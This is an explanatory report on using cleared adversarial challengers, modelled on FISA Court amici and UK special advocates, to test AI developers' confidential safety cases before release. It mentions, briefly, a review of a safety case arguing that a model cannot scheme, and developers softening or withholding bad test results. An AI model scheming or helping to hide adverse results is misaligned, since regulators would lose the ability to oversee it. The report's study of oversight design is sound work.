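# Cleared adversarial challengers in confidential AI regulatory review

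## Why confidential reviews hear only one side, and what a cleared challenger does

A cleared challenger is an independent person or team with access to confidential material who argues against, or tests, the claims of a party seeking approval. The best-known examples work in courts that handle national-security secrets. In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) rules on government requests for foreign intelligence surveillance, normally in secret, and can appoint outside lawyers and technical experts to advise it. In the United Kingdom, special advocates are lawyers who act in hearings from which a court has excluded one of the parties. Both arrangements exist because a judge must rule on claims based on secret material that the person with the strongest reason to dispute those claims is not allowed to see.

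Reviews of advanced AI models have this problem too. Before releasing a powerful new model, a developer may have to persuade a government body that the model is safe enough. Much of the evidence is material that the developer, the state or both want to keep secret. The developer therefore chooses which facts to present, and nobody challenges its case unless the rules assign someone to do so.

### Hearing one side

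A proceeding is ex parte when the decision-maker hears only one side. Many ex parte proceedings are routine. For example, a judge may grant an urgent restraining order after hearing from only one party, and the other party can contest it days later. Secret proceedings often lack that chance to contest the decision, because the absent party may never learn that a hearing took place.

Singh (2020), in *Fairness and National Security*, a lecture he gave as a serving appeal judge in England, listed the familiar features of an ordinary hearing. The parties attend, choose their own lawyers, and see and hear everything the other side puts forward. The public can usually watch, and the judge usually gives reasons in public. Each party also has to hand over relevant documents it would rather not use. National-security cases change every one of these features to some extent. Singh recalled a case from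 his years as a barrister in which he and his client spent most of the day outside the hearing, then learned that the client had won for reasons neither of them was allowed to know.

The duty to hand over documents probably matters most for a review of safety claims. In an ordinary dispute, the opponent can obtain a memo or test result that undermines the other side's account. Without an opponent, the judge sees only what the applicant files and what the judge thinks to ask for.

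The standard legal remedy for this is a duty of candour. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal* (1984), a professional rule that the state replaced in 2006, required a lawyer in an ex parte proceeding to tell the judge every known fact that bears on the decision, helpful or not, because such a proceeding has "no balance of presentation by opposing advocates". The duty does constrain lawyers, but it covers only what they know. They cannot disclose a mistake that nobody on their team has noticed, or the weakness of an inference that everyone on the team finds convincing.

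Judges have long argued that claims are decided differently when someone contests them. Singh quotes Mr Justice Megarry, who wrote in a 1970 judgment that the law's path is strewn with "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not". The Justice Gap, a magazine about law, quotes Lord Kerr in the UK Supreme Court's 2011 *Al Rawi* case: "To be truly valuable, evidence must be capable of withstanding challenge." Both judges spoke from experience, but neither measured how often a challenge changes a decision or whether it changes it for the better.

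Some competent judges and regulators surely ask hard questions without a challenger's help, but this is harder in AI than in many other subjects because the developer knows so much more than the reviewer. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) think developers will probably keep this advantage over regulators. Expertise is concentrated in the companies, they learn about their own models before anyone else, and some of what their staff know is hard to convey even when the law requires them to share it. A regulator will also struggle to ask about a test that the developer ran but left out of the file.

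### Why secrecy excludes the natural opponent

The target of a surveillance request is the person best placed to contest it, but telling the target would defeat the surveillance. Someone fighting deportation on security grounds might recognise an informant from the details of the evidence. The natural opponents of an AI model are harder to identify. A rival developer has the skill to find flaws in the company's argument, but would also learn its trade secrets. Independent researchers have the skill too, but the company has no assurance that they would keep the information confidential. The general public would suffer if the model proved dangerous, but no agency can show the public how to get round the model's safeguards.

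One response is to keep secret evidence out of the decision altogether. English courts do this under a doctrine called public interest immunity. Singh explains that if a court agrees a document must stay secret on this ground, neither party can use it and the court cannot consider it. This treats both parties equally, but it would not work for an AI review, where most of the safety evidence is confidential and a regulator that set it aside would have little left to decide on.

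The other response is to let in a trusted substitute for the missing opponent, someone with a security clearance. A clearance is a government finding that a person is eligible to see classified information, but it does not by itself give access to any file. Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains that the holder should also have a demonstrated "need to know" the particular material, and that private contractors can hold clearances as well as government employees. Someone outside government can therefore be admitted to a secret hearing, provided that somebody decides they need to see the material.

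For AI, clearance covers only part of the problem because it governs state secrets. A company's training methods are not classified just because they are valuable, and contracts usually protect them instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests, for example, that part of a review team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. A challenger would probably need permission from both the state and the developer whose claims they would be attacking.

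### Safety cases

The document at the centre of such a review would often be a safety case. Buhl and colleagues define it as an argument, laid out in steps and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use under stated conditions. A pile of test results does not qualify, and nor does a checklist of good practices that the developer followed. The developer has to explain why the results show that the risk is acceptable, and the starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces. A very short safety case for a chatbot might run as follows:

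- Claim: releasing this model to anyone with a free account does not create an unacceptable risk that somebody will use it to build a biological weapon.
- Evidence: the model failed a set of laboratory-planning tasks that experts had chosen as the point at which its help would become dangerous.
- Reasoning: a model that cannot do these tasks, even when testers try hard to make it succeed, cannot give a weapon-builder the help that matters.

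Buhl and colleagues sketch a longer argument of this type, known as an inability argument. In it, they define unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They offer the argument as an illustration and do not claim it would be sound for a real model.

A sceptic could challenge even the three-line version in several ways. The testers may not have tried hard enough, and a determined user would get further. The experts may have picked the wrong tasks. Or the model may be safe on the day of release but less safe a year later, once people have built better software around it; the sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a safety margin for this. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if correct, would undermine a claim or a step of reasoning. In an AI review, a cleared challenger would mostly look for defeaters and press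 them.

Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, though there is little empirical evidence either way. Critics say that safety cases create a false sense of assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write or review. This criticism is a reason to take the review stage seriously, since a persuasive safety case that nobody challenges may be worse than none if it makes officials overconfident.

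### What a licence would add

Under licensing, a developer may not release a model, or perhaps may not use it internally, until an authority approves. Buhl and colleagues note that in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must already approve a safety case before it grants a licence to build or operate facilities.

Compulsory testing is weaker than the power to block a release. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed US framework, points out that the framework would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate each model before release but would not let it block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. By contrast, a proposal that the AI developer Anthropic put to Congress in June 2026 would give the government legal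 authority to block or delay a deployment that posed catastrophic risks, according to Quartz (2026). The rules would apply only to models that took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations) to train, and only to companies with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development.

A challenger needs a decision-maker to persuade. An authority that can refuse approval gives the challenger a decision to argue about and a time to do so, whereas an objection to a published score has no particular decision to influence if the authority can do nothing more than publish it. The present US arrangements fall somewhere in between. The White House framework for testing new models is voluntary, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), but *The Many Open Questions About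 the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) treats it as a licensing system in practice. In mid-October 2026 the government had still not published the framework.

### What the parties want to keep secret

Some of the secrecy around AI safety claims is easy to justify. A full account of a company's security measures would help anyone trying to steal the model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers describe their security programmes publicly at a high level and give the details to a designated agency on request. Results from tests of dangerous capabilities can show an attacker what a model is good for, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A government may have its own reasons to classify such results,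 for instance where they reveal what its weapons specialists consider difficult. Training methods and model internals (the numerical weights and the records of what happens inside the system as it runs) are commercial assets that can also help people defeat safeguards.

The same confidentiality protects poor work. Brundage and colleagues observe that an outsider who reads only the public record can seldom tell under what conditions a developer ran a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. Developers who do give outside assessors non-public information have considerable influence over when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors may publish. None of this requires bad faith, since an honest team can still suffer from confirmation bias. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, a 2026 paper on reviewing a Google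 DeepMind safety case, names both confirmation bias and conflicted incentives as problems that outside review should counter.

Confidentiality also hides the regulator's work. Buhl and colleagues list this as a drawback of safety cases compared with fixed rules, because third parties have difficulty judging whether the regulator examined a safety case properly if it is not fully public. They suggest that regulators could publish guidance on how they review, explain individual decisions, or submit to audits. A challenger is therefore one of several possible remedies, and its cost has to be justified against cheaper ones.

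### Amicus, special advocate, auditor, evaluator

People who discuss outside scrutiny of AI tend to use these words loosely. The roles differ in what the person is there to do, as the biological-weapon example shows.

An evaluator runs tests on a model and reports the results. In the example, an evaluator would rerun the laboratory-planning tasks, perhaps with more effort, and report how many the model completed. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute both do this kind of work before some models are released, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that developers then fixed. An evaluator need not take a view on whether the model should be released.

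An auditor reaches a neutral conclusion on whether claims or practices meet a standard. Brundage and colleagues want auditors with deep access to non-public information to verify what developers say about safety and security, and to assess their systems and practices. In the example, an auditor would check whether the developer ran the tests it describes and whether those tests met the field's standards, and would report it if both were true.

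An amicus curiae, or "friend of the court", advises the judge. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISA Court), the amicus is a cleared outsider who, under the U.S. Code, may address only the specific issues that the court identifies. The amicus may offer arguments for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties, or information about intelligence collection or communications technology. The court's list, *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae*, includes a law professor and several technology executives. In the example, an amicus might answer the regulator's question about whether tests on an early version of the model can support the release of the final one. An amicus often argues against the government, but is not required to oppose the application as a whole.

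A special advocate does take a side. The official notes to the UK's *Justice and Security Act 2013* describe a security-cleared lawyer who represents the excluded party's interests but is not responsible to that party. Singh explains that the special advocate generally cannot communicate with the excluded person after seeing the secret material, and so cannot find out how that person might have answered it. In the example, it is not obvious who the excluded person would be. The public has no alibi to offer, so the limit on communication might hinder an AI advocate less than it hinders a lawyer in a deportation case. But an advocate for "the public" has no client whose interests settle what to argue for, and some of the public would like the model released.

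One UK regulatory scheme comes close to the AI case. Singh mentions the Pathogens Access Appeals Commission, which deals with access to dangerous pathogens. Its rules allow the Attorney General to appoint someone to represent a person whom the commission has excluded from the evidence on national-security grounds. But that advocate represents the individual who wants access, whereas an AI challenger would argue against the company that wants approval.

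The special advocate is a cleared challenger, and so is the amicus when arguing against the government. Auditors and evaluators are not, although a challenger would want to use their findings. An auditor who finds a safety case sound has finished the job, whereas a challenger must keep looking for flaws. This persistence is the role's attraction and also the main worry about it, because someone whose job is to object may delay a sound application as readily as a bad one.

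The surveillance and national-security courts have advocates whose role may be worth copying for AI. That depends partly on their record, both what they have changed and what went wrong in cases where they were absent or could not do their work. It also depends on how well a method that lawyers built for arguing about law and intelligence would work in a technical dispute, where the applicant made the system and understands it better than anyone else involved.

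## FISA Court amici: appointment, access and powers

For most of its history, the FISA Court worked without outside lawyers. Congress created it in 1978, and Attorney General Griffin Bell, who put the bill forward for the Carter administration, wanted its hearings to resemble applications for criminal wiretaps, in which a judge hears only the government. *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (Chin, Yale Law Journal, 2021) recounts Bell's three reasons for excluding an opponent: the executive branch had its own safeguards, surveillance often had to begin quickly, and officials might tell the court less if they feared a leak.

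The comparison with wiretaps had an obvious weakness, since the target of a FISA order, unlike someone whose home the police search, almost never learns of it. It became weaker still after 2004, when the government began asking the court to approve whole programmes. Under Section 702, the court reviews the rules for collecting foreigners' communications, normally once a year, and the agencies then choose the targets themselves. They had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). James Robertson, a former judge of the court, complained that this work had turned it into something like an administrative agency, approving rules for others to follow. An authority that licensed AI models would do much the same, so the Section 702 reviews are probably the court's closest parallel to AI licensing.

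In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, disclosed two mass surveillance programmes that the court had approved on legal theories nobody had contested. That August President Obama called for an adversary to challenge the government's position in appropriate cases. Members of Congress disagreed about how strong the adversary should be. Several bills proposed a standing special advocate who, unlike a British special advocate, would argue for the privacy of the public at large. One would have created a "Constitutional Advocate" required to argue vigorously for readings of the law that minimised surveillance. Other bills only encouraged judges to invite outside lawyers when they wanted them.

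After judges intervened in the debate and critics raised constitutional objections to a standing advocate, Congress chose the weaker design in the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015. It also dropped draft provisions that would have let the outside lawyers appeal. The judges could always invite an amicus, though Chin found only one case of this before 2013, and they accepted seven amicus briefs in the two years after Snowden's disclosures. The Act therefore added only a group of people who already held clearances and a rule about when to call on them.

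### What the statute gives an amicus

Section 1803(i) of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title contains the rules for amici. The presiding judges of the FISA Court and its appeal court, the Court of Review, jointly designate at least five cleared people with relevant legal or technical expertise as eligible to serve. The FISA Court added two lawyers in February 2026, and its list now has six lawyers and four technical experts. A designated person serves only when a judge appoints them to a particular matter.

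Three of the first five members had been Justice Department lawyers. One amicus told Chin that the judges had 180 days to find people who held high-level clearances and knew FISA but no longer worked for the government, and that few people qualified. An AI regulator looking for cleared experts who do not work for a developer might well face the same shortage.

Since 2015 the court has had to appoint an amicus when it thinks an application involves a new or important reading of the law. It can decline only by formally finding that an appointment is "not appropriate". Congress did not define "not appropriate". In any other case the court may appoint an amicus, including a technical expert.

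An appointed amicus depends on the court for access to documents and to other amici. The court decides which documents are relevant to the amicus's duties. The amicus can see classified material only as far as national security permits, and the government need not hand over anything legally privileged. The amicus can consult another designated amicus only if the court agrees that the consultation is relevant. Two of Chin's interviewees confirmed that the court had refused such a request at least once. The judge can still communicate with the government without the amicus. Robert Litt, a former general counsel of ODNI, told Chin that this last rule was meant to stop the government from using an amicus's possible involvement as a reason to withhold information from the judge.

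The right of appeal also favours the government. If the FISA Court refuses an application, the government can appeal to the Court of Review, but an amicus who loses cannot, because an amicus is not a party. The FISA Court can itself refer a question of law to the Court of Review, so a losing amicus depends on the judge who rejected the argument to refer it. As a result, the Court of Review is less likely to see mistakes in the government's favour than mistakes against it.

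### When the court appoints one

Judge Saylor applied the "not appropriate" exception about two weeks after the Act passed, in a case that depended on how to interpret the Act. He accepted that the question was significant and probably novel, but he appointed no amicus because he considered the answer obvious. He reasoned that the court does not need an amicus when a legal question is relatively simple or has only one reasonable answer, and he added in a footnote that expense or delay might also justify not appointing one.

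This has some merit, because a cleared lawyer's time is scarce and every question about a new statute is novel for a while. But a judge who has heard only the government cannot easily tell which answers are obvious. Mr Justice Megarry's open-and-shut cases, which turned out not to be, presumably looked obvious too. One amicus told Chin that Congress probably intended something different.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes the official count of appointments in its annual *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, which must name each amicus and give the number of "not appropriate" findings. Chin's figures for 2015 to 2020 come from these reports.

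| Year | Applications | Amicus appointments | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,010 | 4 | Chin |
| 2016 | 1,752 | 1 | Chin |
| 2017 | 1,614 | 0 | Chin |
| 2018 | 1,318 | 9 | Chin |
| 2019 | 1,010 | 2 | Chin |
| 2020 | 579 | 3 | Chin |
| 2021 | 456 | 7 | Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts |
| 2022 | 358 | 4 | Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts |
| 2023 | 363 | 0 | Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts |
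| 2024 | 352 | 7 | Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts |

(Chin gives the same number of applications for 2015 and 2019. The 2023 figure includes the certifications that the government files for Section 702 programmes, while those for 2021 and 2024 leave them out.)

That makes 37 appointments against roughly 8,800 applications, or about one for every 240. Fewer than 37 matters had an amicus, because the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts each person separately when several work on the same matter, and counts a person twice if they serve in both courts at different stages of a case. Amy Jeffress, a designated amicus and former federal prosecutor, appears to have brought in cleared associates from her law firm in 2018 and 2020, and each associate added one to the total. In 2024, five people held the seven appointments. Two of them, W. Kirby Mayo and Steven Lane, are not on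 the court's current list of designated amici and may also have been assisting a designated amicus.

A low appointment rate alone does not show that judges avoid amici, because in most applications the judge decides whether the facts about one target meet a settled legal test. The House Judiciary Committee wrote in 2015 that it did not intend the amicus rule for such routine cases. The court's record on Section 702 is harder to defend. It appointed amici for its 2015 and 2018 reviews but not for those of 2016, 2017 or 2019, and did not explain why. Chin thinks these reviews raise significant legal questions by almost any definition, which is hard to dispute because a single approval covers hundreds of millions of communications a year.

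The annual reports also show that on seven occasions between 2017 and 2020, after the court told the government that it was considering an amicus, the government withdrew the proposed application or changed it so that it no longer raised a new legal question. There were no such cases in 2024. The amici may not deserve credit for these changes. One amicus told Chin that the government may have feared losing the argument, wanted to keep some information from the amicus, or found another way to get the intelligence, in which case the prospect of a challenger would have changed only where the government took its request.

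John Cline, a member of the original panel, was the only amicus at the time with significant experience of criminal defence in FISA cases. By December 2017, the courts had neither appointed Cline to a matter nor made any contact in two years. Cline resigned, writing that staying on might create a false impression of participating in the courts' work. Any panel of this type carries that risk, since a list of respected names can reassure the public even if nobody consults them.

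### The procedures Jeffress could not obtain

Jeffress's first appointment shows what an amicus can do with partial access. In 2015 the court asked her to advise on its annual Section 702 review, and she filed her brief in October, a month before the standing panel took effect. The review partly covered the FBI's minimisation procedures, the rules on how the agency may keep, search and share what it collects about Americans. She received the government's submissions, related earlier decisions, and a briefing from Judge Hogan and the court's staff. She also received an unclassified report on Section 702 by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog.

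Jeffress still could not get the FBI's 2011 procedures, which she needed for her argument. The court had approved them, and the government could rely on that precedent unless the 2015 version differed in some way that mattered. Jeffress tried to show that it did, but she had to tell the court in a footnote that she did not know whether the wording was the same. The FBI had the earlier text, and the court had presumably kept a copy.

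Judge Hogan approved the 2015 procedures that November without accepting her objection, but he ordered the government to report cases in which FBI staff read Americans' communications after a search that was not for foreign intelligence. It is impossible to tell whether the missing document would have changed the result, and a proper comparison might have gone against her. An AI challenger could easily end up in the same position if, for example, a developer argued that a new model had the same safeguards as one the regulator approved last year, and the challenger had access only to the new file.

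Her working conditions were also poor. She was preparing a case against the Justice Department, but she could read classified material only in a secure conference room at one of the department's offices, and she could not use the room after five o'clock or at weekends.

### What the amici told Chin

Chin interviewed six current and former amici, two former FISA judges and three former senior government lawyers. Their accounts of the court's secret work are hard to check from outside, and people who accept such a post may be inclined to think it worthwhile. Even so, the interviews are the best available evidence on how the panel worked in its first six years.

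They say the facilities have improved. The amici now have their own suite in a Washington courthouse, with secure computers and access at any hour. Several thought that the judges, many of whom had been unenthusiastic at first, had come to find the amici useful.

Amici still had no cleared staff to do research, help with briefs or even proofread them. The opposing lawyers, from the Justice Department's National Security Division, work on FISA full time and know what the agencies have requested before and what earlier judges allowed. One amicus admitted that the work would have been better if someone had been able to review it. The court can reduce this disadvantage by appointing several amici at once, as it did in a 2020 case when it paired the lawyer David Kris with the technologist Ben Johnson, but an amicus cannot insist on it.

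Two amici said in interviews that access to information was the part of the system most in need of reform. They wanted unredacted copies of every past decision, freedom to consult one another without asking permission each time, and a presumption that they would receive all relevant information. These requests seem reasonable, since amici already hold high-level clearances.

The five amici disagreed about their role. Two thought an amicus should give the court an independent opinion, and one of them compared this to a law clerk advising a judge. Two others believed they should argue for Americans' privacy and civil liberties. The fifth would do some of both. The statute allows all of these views, which is a problem for anyone who treats the panel as a model of adversarial challenge. When an amicus agrees with the government, the judge may not know whether the amicus tried hard to find an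 objection or didn't consider that part of the job.

The harm that opponents of the panel had predicted did not appear. Jim Baker, the FBI's general counsel from 2014 to 2017, told Chin that amici had not substantially interfered with the collection of timely intelligence, and Litt saw no disadvantages. Both men had worked for agencies that any delay would have hurt, so their evidence carries some weight. But judges used amici sparingly, as Baker stressed, and both men warned that sending them into large numbers of individual cases would slow things down. Baker did not have this worry about Section 702 reviews, because the process is already so long that another thirty days would do no substantial harm. In 2015 the government told the court that it could wait an extra sixty to ninety days.

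### Whether judges and their staff are challenge enough

Defenders of the older system argue that the court already has people whose job is to question the government. Steven Bradbury, who led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under President George W. Bush, told Congress in 2014 that a special advocate would duplicate the work of the court's legal advisers, permanent staff lawyers who know its precedents well. Except in emergencies, the government must submit a draft application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A legal adviser examines the draft, questions the government's lawyers by telephone and email, and writes an analysis for the judge, who can then approve the application without a hearing. The government sometimes revises or drops its request during this review.

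The figures partly support Bradbury. In 2024, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the FISA Court made substantive changes to the orders sought in 69 of 352 applications, about one in five. It refused parts of another 15 and rejected none outright. The changes included shorter periods of surveillance, different descriptions of the target and new reporting duties. For 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported to Congress that the court had modified 82 of the 257 orders the government proposed for electronic surveillance or physical searches, nearly a third. Most of these changes were made at the draft stage. The court modified the orders in only eight of the 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, so looking only at final applications understates how much the court objects.

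All this makes it hard to call the court a rubber stamp, but it is a weaker argument against having a challenger. The advisers have no investigators and, like the judges, work mainly from the government's account of the facts. Cline thought an amicus would be no better off in this respect, at least in cases about a single target. The difference between an adviser and an opponent is clearer on questions of law. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the advisers do not contest the government's arguments as an opposing party would. One amicus praised the advisers' quality but described a repetitive process in which the same people used the same forms and nobody brought a fresh view to the file.

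Another concern is informal communication with the court. Andrew Weissmann, a former FBI general counsel, told Chin that lawyers seeking an ordinary criminal wiretap learn to put everything they tell the court in writing, and that he was confident this does not happen in the FISA process. Telephone calls are quick, but they leave no written record for an amicus who joins the case later.

### What Congress changed in 2024

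In April 2024 the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) renewed Section 702 for two years and changed parts of the amicus rules. The most important addition requires the court to appoint an amicus for Section 702 reviews unless it finds that doing so is not appropriate or is likely to cause undue delay. Where practicable, the amicus should know about both privacy and intelligence collection. In 2016, 2017 and 2019, judges went without an amicus and did not explain why. They can still go without one, but must now make one of the two findings. In 2024 the courts made neither finding.

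RISAA also narrowed the role by confining amici to the issues the court identifies. Two of Chin's interviewees had felt free to raise other points when they thought it right, but a successor who notices an unexpected problem may first have to persuade the judge to widen the question. In a smaller change, recorded in the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Electronic Surveillance* subchapter, Congress inserted the words "of United States persons" into the provision that directs amici to offer arguments for privacy and civil liberties. The agencies may target only foreigners under Section 702, yet an amicus can now argue for foreigners' privacy only if it is relevant to an issue the court has raised.

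When the court appoints an amicus in a Section 702 matter, it must rule within 60 days of the government's submission or of the appointment, whichever deadline comes first, unless a judge finds extraordinary circumstances. Since the submission normally comes first, a late appointment shortens the amicus's time without moving the deadline. If the court takes 20 days to appoint someone, the amicus and the judge have 40 days to read the file, exchange arguments and produce a decision. In 2015 the government was content with an extension longer than the 60 days RISAA allows for the entire review.

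For individual surveillance, RISAA relied on the court's own lawyers instead. When the government applies for electronic surveillance of an American, one or more attorneys designated by the presiding judge must now give the judge a written analysis of the evidence and any material weaknesses in the application. They must also recommend whether to approve, deny or modify it, ask for more information, or attach conditions. The judge therefore gets a written critique in fact-heavy cases that amici seldom see. However, the attorneys have no duty to argue for refusal, and the section gives them no power to gather evidence.

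Chin would create a permanent office to act as a true adversary to the government, an idea Congress rejected in 2015. The office would also audit applications after the court had approved them, which no amicus does. It could hire cleared staff and build up its own knowledge of past cases, which would address several of the complaints in the interviews. In 2020 members of Congress considered less ambitious changes, including better access to information and a right for amici to appeal, but the present statute has no right of appeal and no standing advocate.

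Bell's old objections would apply more strongly to such an office than to the present panel. The good record on delay comes from a few dozen appointments and doesn't show how officials would behave if they faced an opponent in every case. The evidence is better for an advocate in every Section 702 review, since there is roughly one a year and even the FBI's former general counsel thought that review could wait for an amicus.

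## What amici changed in FISA Court rulings, and the Carter Page case they never saw

Amici have changed some FISA Court rulings, though less than the reformers of 2015 hoped. In *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts*, Patel and Koreh studied the panel's first five years, when ten people served in 13 cases. The government had released decisions in nine of those cases and amicus briefs in six, so for some arguments the only public record is a judge's summary. Both authors worked at the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance. They set a demanding standard by asking whether the court had become more protective of individual rights.

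A judge who rules the way an amicus urged may do so for a different reason. A published opinion usually shows whether the judge accepted the amicus's argument, but it can't show what the judge would have decided without the amicus.

### The 2016 appeal over dialled digits

A pen register records the digits dialled on a telephone. American investigators can use one without a warrant because the Supreme Court held in the 1970s that callers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in numbers they give to the telephone company. But pen registers also record digits entered after a call connects, such as an extension, a passcode or a bank account number. The FISA Court had let the government collect all of these later digits since 2006, on the basis that no technology could separate those used for further dialling from the rest. It generally barred investigators from using any digits that were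 not for dialling.

In criminal cases, ordinary federal courts had uniformly refused to treat the later digits as mere dialling information. Early in 2016 a FISA judge considered this conflict serious enough to send the question to the Court of Review. The government had filed its application on 21 January, one day before the existing authorisation expired, so the judge had no time to appoint an amicus. An applicant who files late can therefore avoid a challenger at the first stage, intentionally or not.

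The Court of Review appointed an amicus, Marc Zwillinger, a privacy lawyer who had represented Yahoo before the same court in 2008. Zwillinger argued that every digit pressed after a call connects is content, which the government needs a warrant to collect, and that the statutory definition of a pen register does not allow collecting any content. The court disagreed on both points, and the government carried on as before. The court held that digits used for further dialling are not content, and that Congress had expected pen registers to pick up some content, provided the government used reasonably available technology to limit it. It also relied on its earlier ruling that foreign intelligence work is exempt from the usual warrant requirement.

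Zwillinger lost even though decisions from ordinary courts supported his argument. Patel and Koreh found that amici repeatedly cite decisions from outside the FISA system, and the judges answer that foreign intelligence is different.

### FBI searches of Americans' messages, 2018 and 2019

Section 702 surveillance of foreigners also picks up the messages of Americans in touch with them. FBI staff can then search the stored messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant. In the 2015 review, Amy Jeffress asked the court to make FBI staff write down a reason for each such search, as the NSA and CIA already did. The court refused. It had approved the FBI's practice since 2009.

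By 2018 there was much more evidence of improper searches. In 2017 and 2018, FBI staff ran at least 78,475 searches that failed the legal standard, which required each search to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. In March 2017, against the advice of the FBI's general counsel, they searched for 70,000 identifiers linked to people with access to FBI buildings and systems. Judge Boasberg thought the Justice Department's overseers could easily have missed other large violations, because they checked few searches and left long gaps between visits to some field offices.

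The court again appointed Jeffress, along with John Cella, an associate at her law firm, and Jonathan Cedarbaum, a former senior Justice Department lawyer. The three won some points and lost others.

| Question | The amici's argument | Judge Boasberg's ruling, October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Does each search need its own justification under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches? | Yes | Declined to say so, but found the FBI's procedures unlawful in practice under the court's older test, which weighs all the circumstances together |
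| What should the FBI do about it? | Make staff write down why they are searching for an American | Agreed |
| Must the FBI record which search terms belong to Americans? | Yes, under a 2018 statute | Agreed |
| Do the 2018 limits on collecting messages that only mention a target cover data held by internet companies? | Yes, and some of the NSA's new collection falls under them | The limits apply, but this collection does not fall under them |

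Judge Boasberg adopted the amici's argument most clearly on record-keeping. Congress had asked an inspector general to report on anything that made it hard for the FBI to count its searches for Americans, and the government argued that this request excused the FBI from counting them. The amici replied that Congress had created a new duty and wanted oversight of how the FBI carried it out. Boasberg wrote that they had "the better of the exchange". Patel and Koreh think the statute was so clear that he could hardly have ruled otherwise.

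On the Fourth Amendment, the amici got the result they wanted, but for a reason they had not given. The reason mattered because, if each search had needed its own justification, Judge Boasberg would have had to decide whether the FBI could run "batch" searches. In a batch search, staff search for a whole group of people at once, such as everyone who works at a company, because one unidentified member may be of interest. Boasberg remarked that these searches seemed to conflict with the FBI's own rules, but he took no particular action on them.

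The written reason was a compromise. The amici first wanted FBI staff to record a reason before running a search, but at a hearing in September 2018 they accepted that staff could record it after the search and before opening the messages. The compromise covers far fewer searches, and staff can still see metadata, such as who has been in contact with whom, without recording a reason. The Court of Review later called the requirement a "ministerial procedure" that might take a single sentence or a tick in a box.

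The government appealed the record-keeping order and the finding that its search procedures were unlawful. In July 2019 the Court of Review, with the same three amici, upheld the record-keeping order. It did not rule on the search procedures because the FBI would have to rewrite them anyway, but it endorsed the written-reason requirement, which the FBI adopted within weeks. The amici could not appeal the points they had lost, so one judge's view on those stood.

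The FBI and other courts later took some of the positions on which the amici had lost. By late 2023 the FBI was requiring staff to enter a reason before searching, and in 2024 it added this to its formal procedures, along with a rule that an FBI lawyer must approve batch searches, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications*. The amici had proposed requiring a reason five years earlier, although the FBI may have adopted it for other reasons. Their constitutional argument succeeded outside the FISA system. In 2019 a federal appeals court, hearing a terrorism defendant's challenge, held that a search of stored Section 702 data needs its own Fourth Amendment analysis. In December 2024 a trial judge in the same case became the first to hold that such searches require a warrant or a recognised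 exception, according to Just Security's *Court Says Warrant Needed for U.S. Person Queries of FISA Section 702*.

### How much the amici contributed

Patel and Koreh concluded that amici mostly lost their legal arguments, and that the courts forced changes on the government only when the evidence of rule-breaking was overwhelming. Even then, most of the changes were modest and procedural. Many applications raise questions the court has already decided, often several times, and judges seldom want to hear that they were wrong. Judges also gave little weight to civil liberties risks until someone showed them actual abuse. The government usually holds the evidence of abuse, so an amicus has to wait for it to report that evidence.

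The Section 702 review that began in 2016 supports this conclusion, because it produced a large change with no amicus. The NSA had been collecting messages that mentioned a target, even if neither the sender nor the recipient was one. In October 2016 the court learned that NSA staff had for years broken the rules for searching this material. Judge Collyer criticised the agency's "lack of candor" and would not renew the programme until the government dealt with the problem. By April 2017 the NSA had decided to stop collecting such messages.

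That case also shows the disadvantage of having no amicus. In the same April 2017 ruling, Collyer allowed the NSA to search the rest of the material for Americans' names, which the rules had previously prohibited. She reasoned that the material would now contain much less about Americans who were of no interest. She may have been right, but the step was new and debatable, and nobody argued against it.

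An amicus who loses can also prompt a judge to ask for information. In 2015 the court rejected Jeffress's proposal but ordered the government to report certain searches, and Patel and Koreh consider those reports critical to the 2018 case. In 2018 Boasberg likewise rejected the amici's view of the NSA's new collection but ordered the government to explain how it stayed within the limits and to report on its monitoring. Such orders may be the most useful thing the amici have achieved, although they take years to have an effect and depend on honest reporting.

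The main argument for amici in Patel and Koreh's study is that judges have had to answer civil-liberties arguments in opinions that the public can read. In one example, the American Civil Liberties Union and a Yale law clinic wanted to see the blacked-out parts of four opinions on bulk data collection. The Court of Review appointed Laura Donohue, a law professor at Georgetown, to advise on whether they could bring the claim. In 2018 it decided that they could, as she had argued, but it did not mention her arguments.

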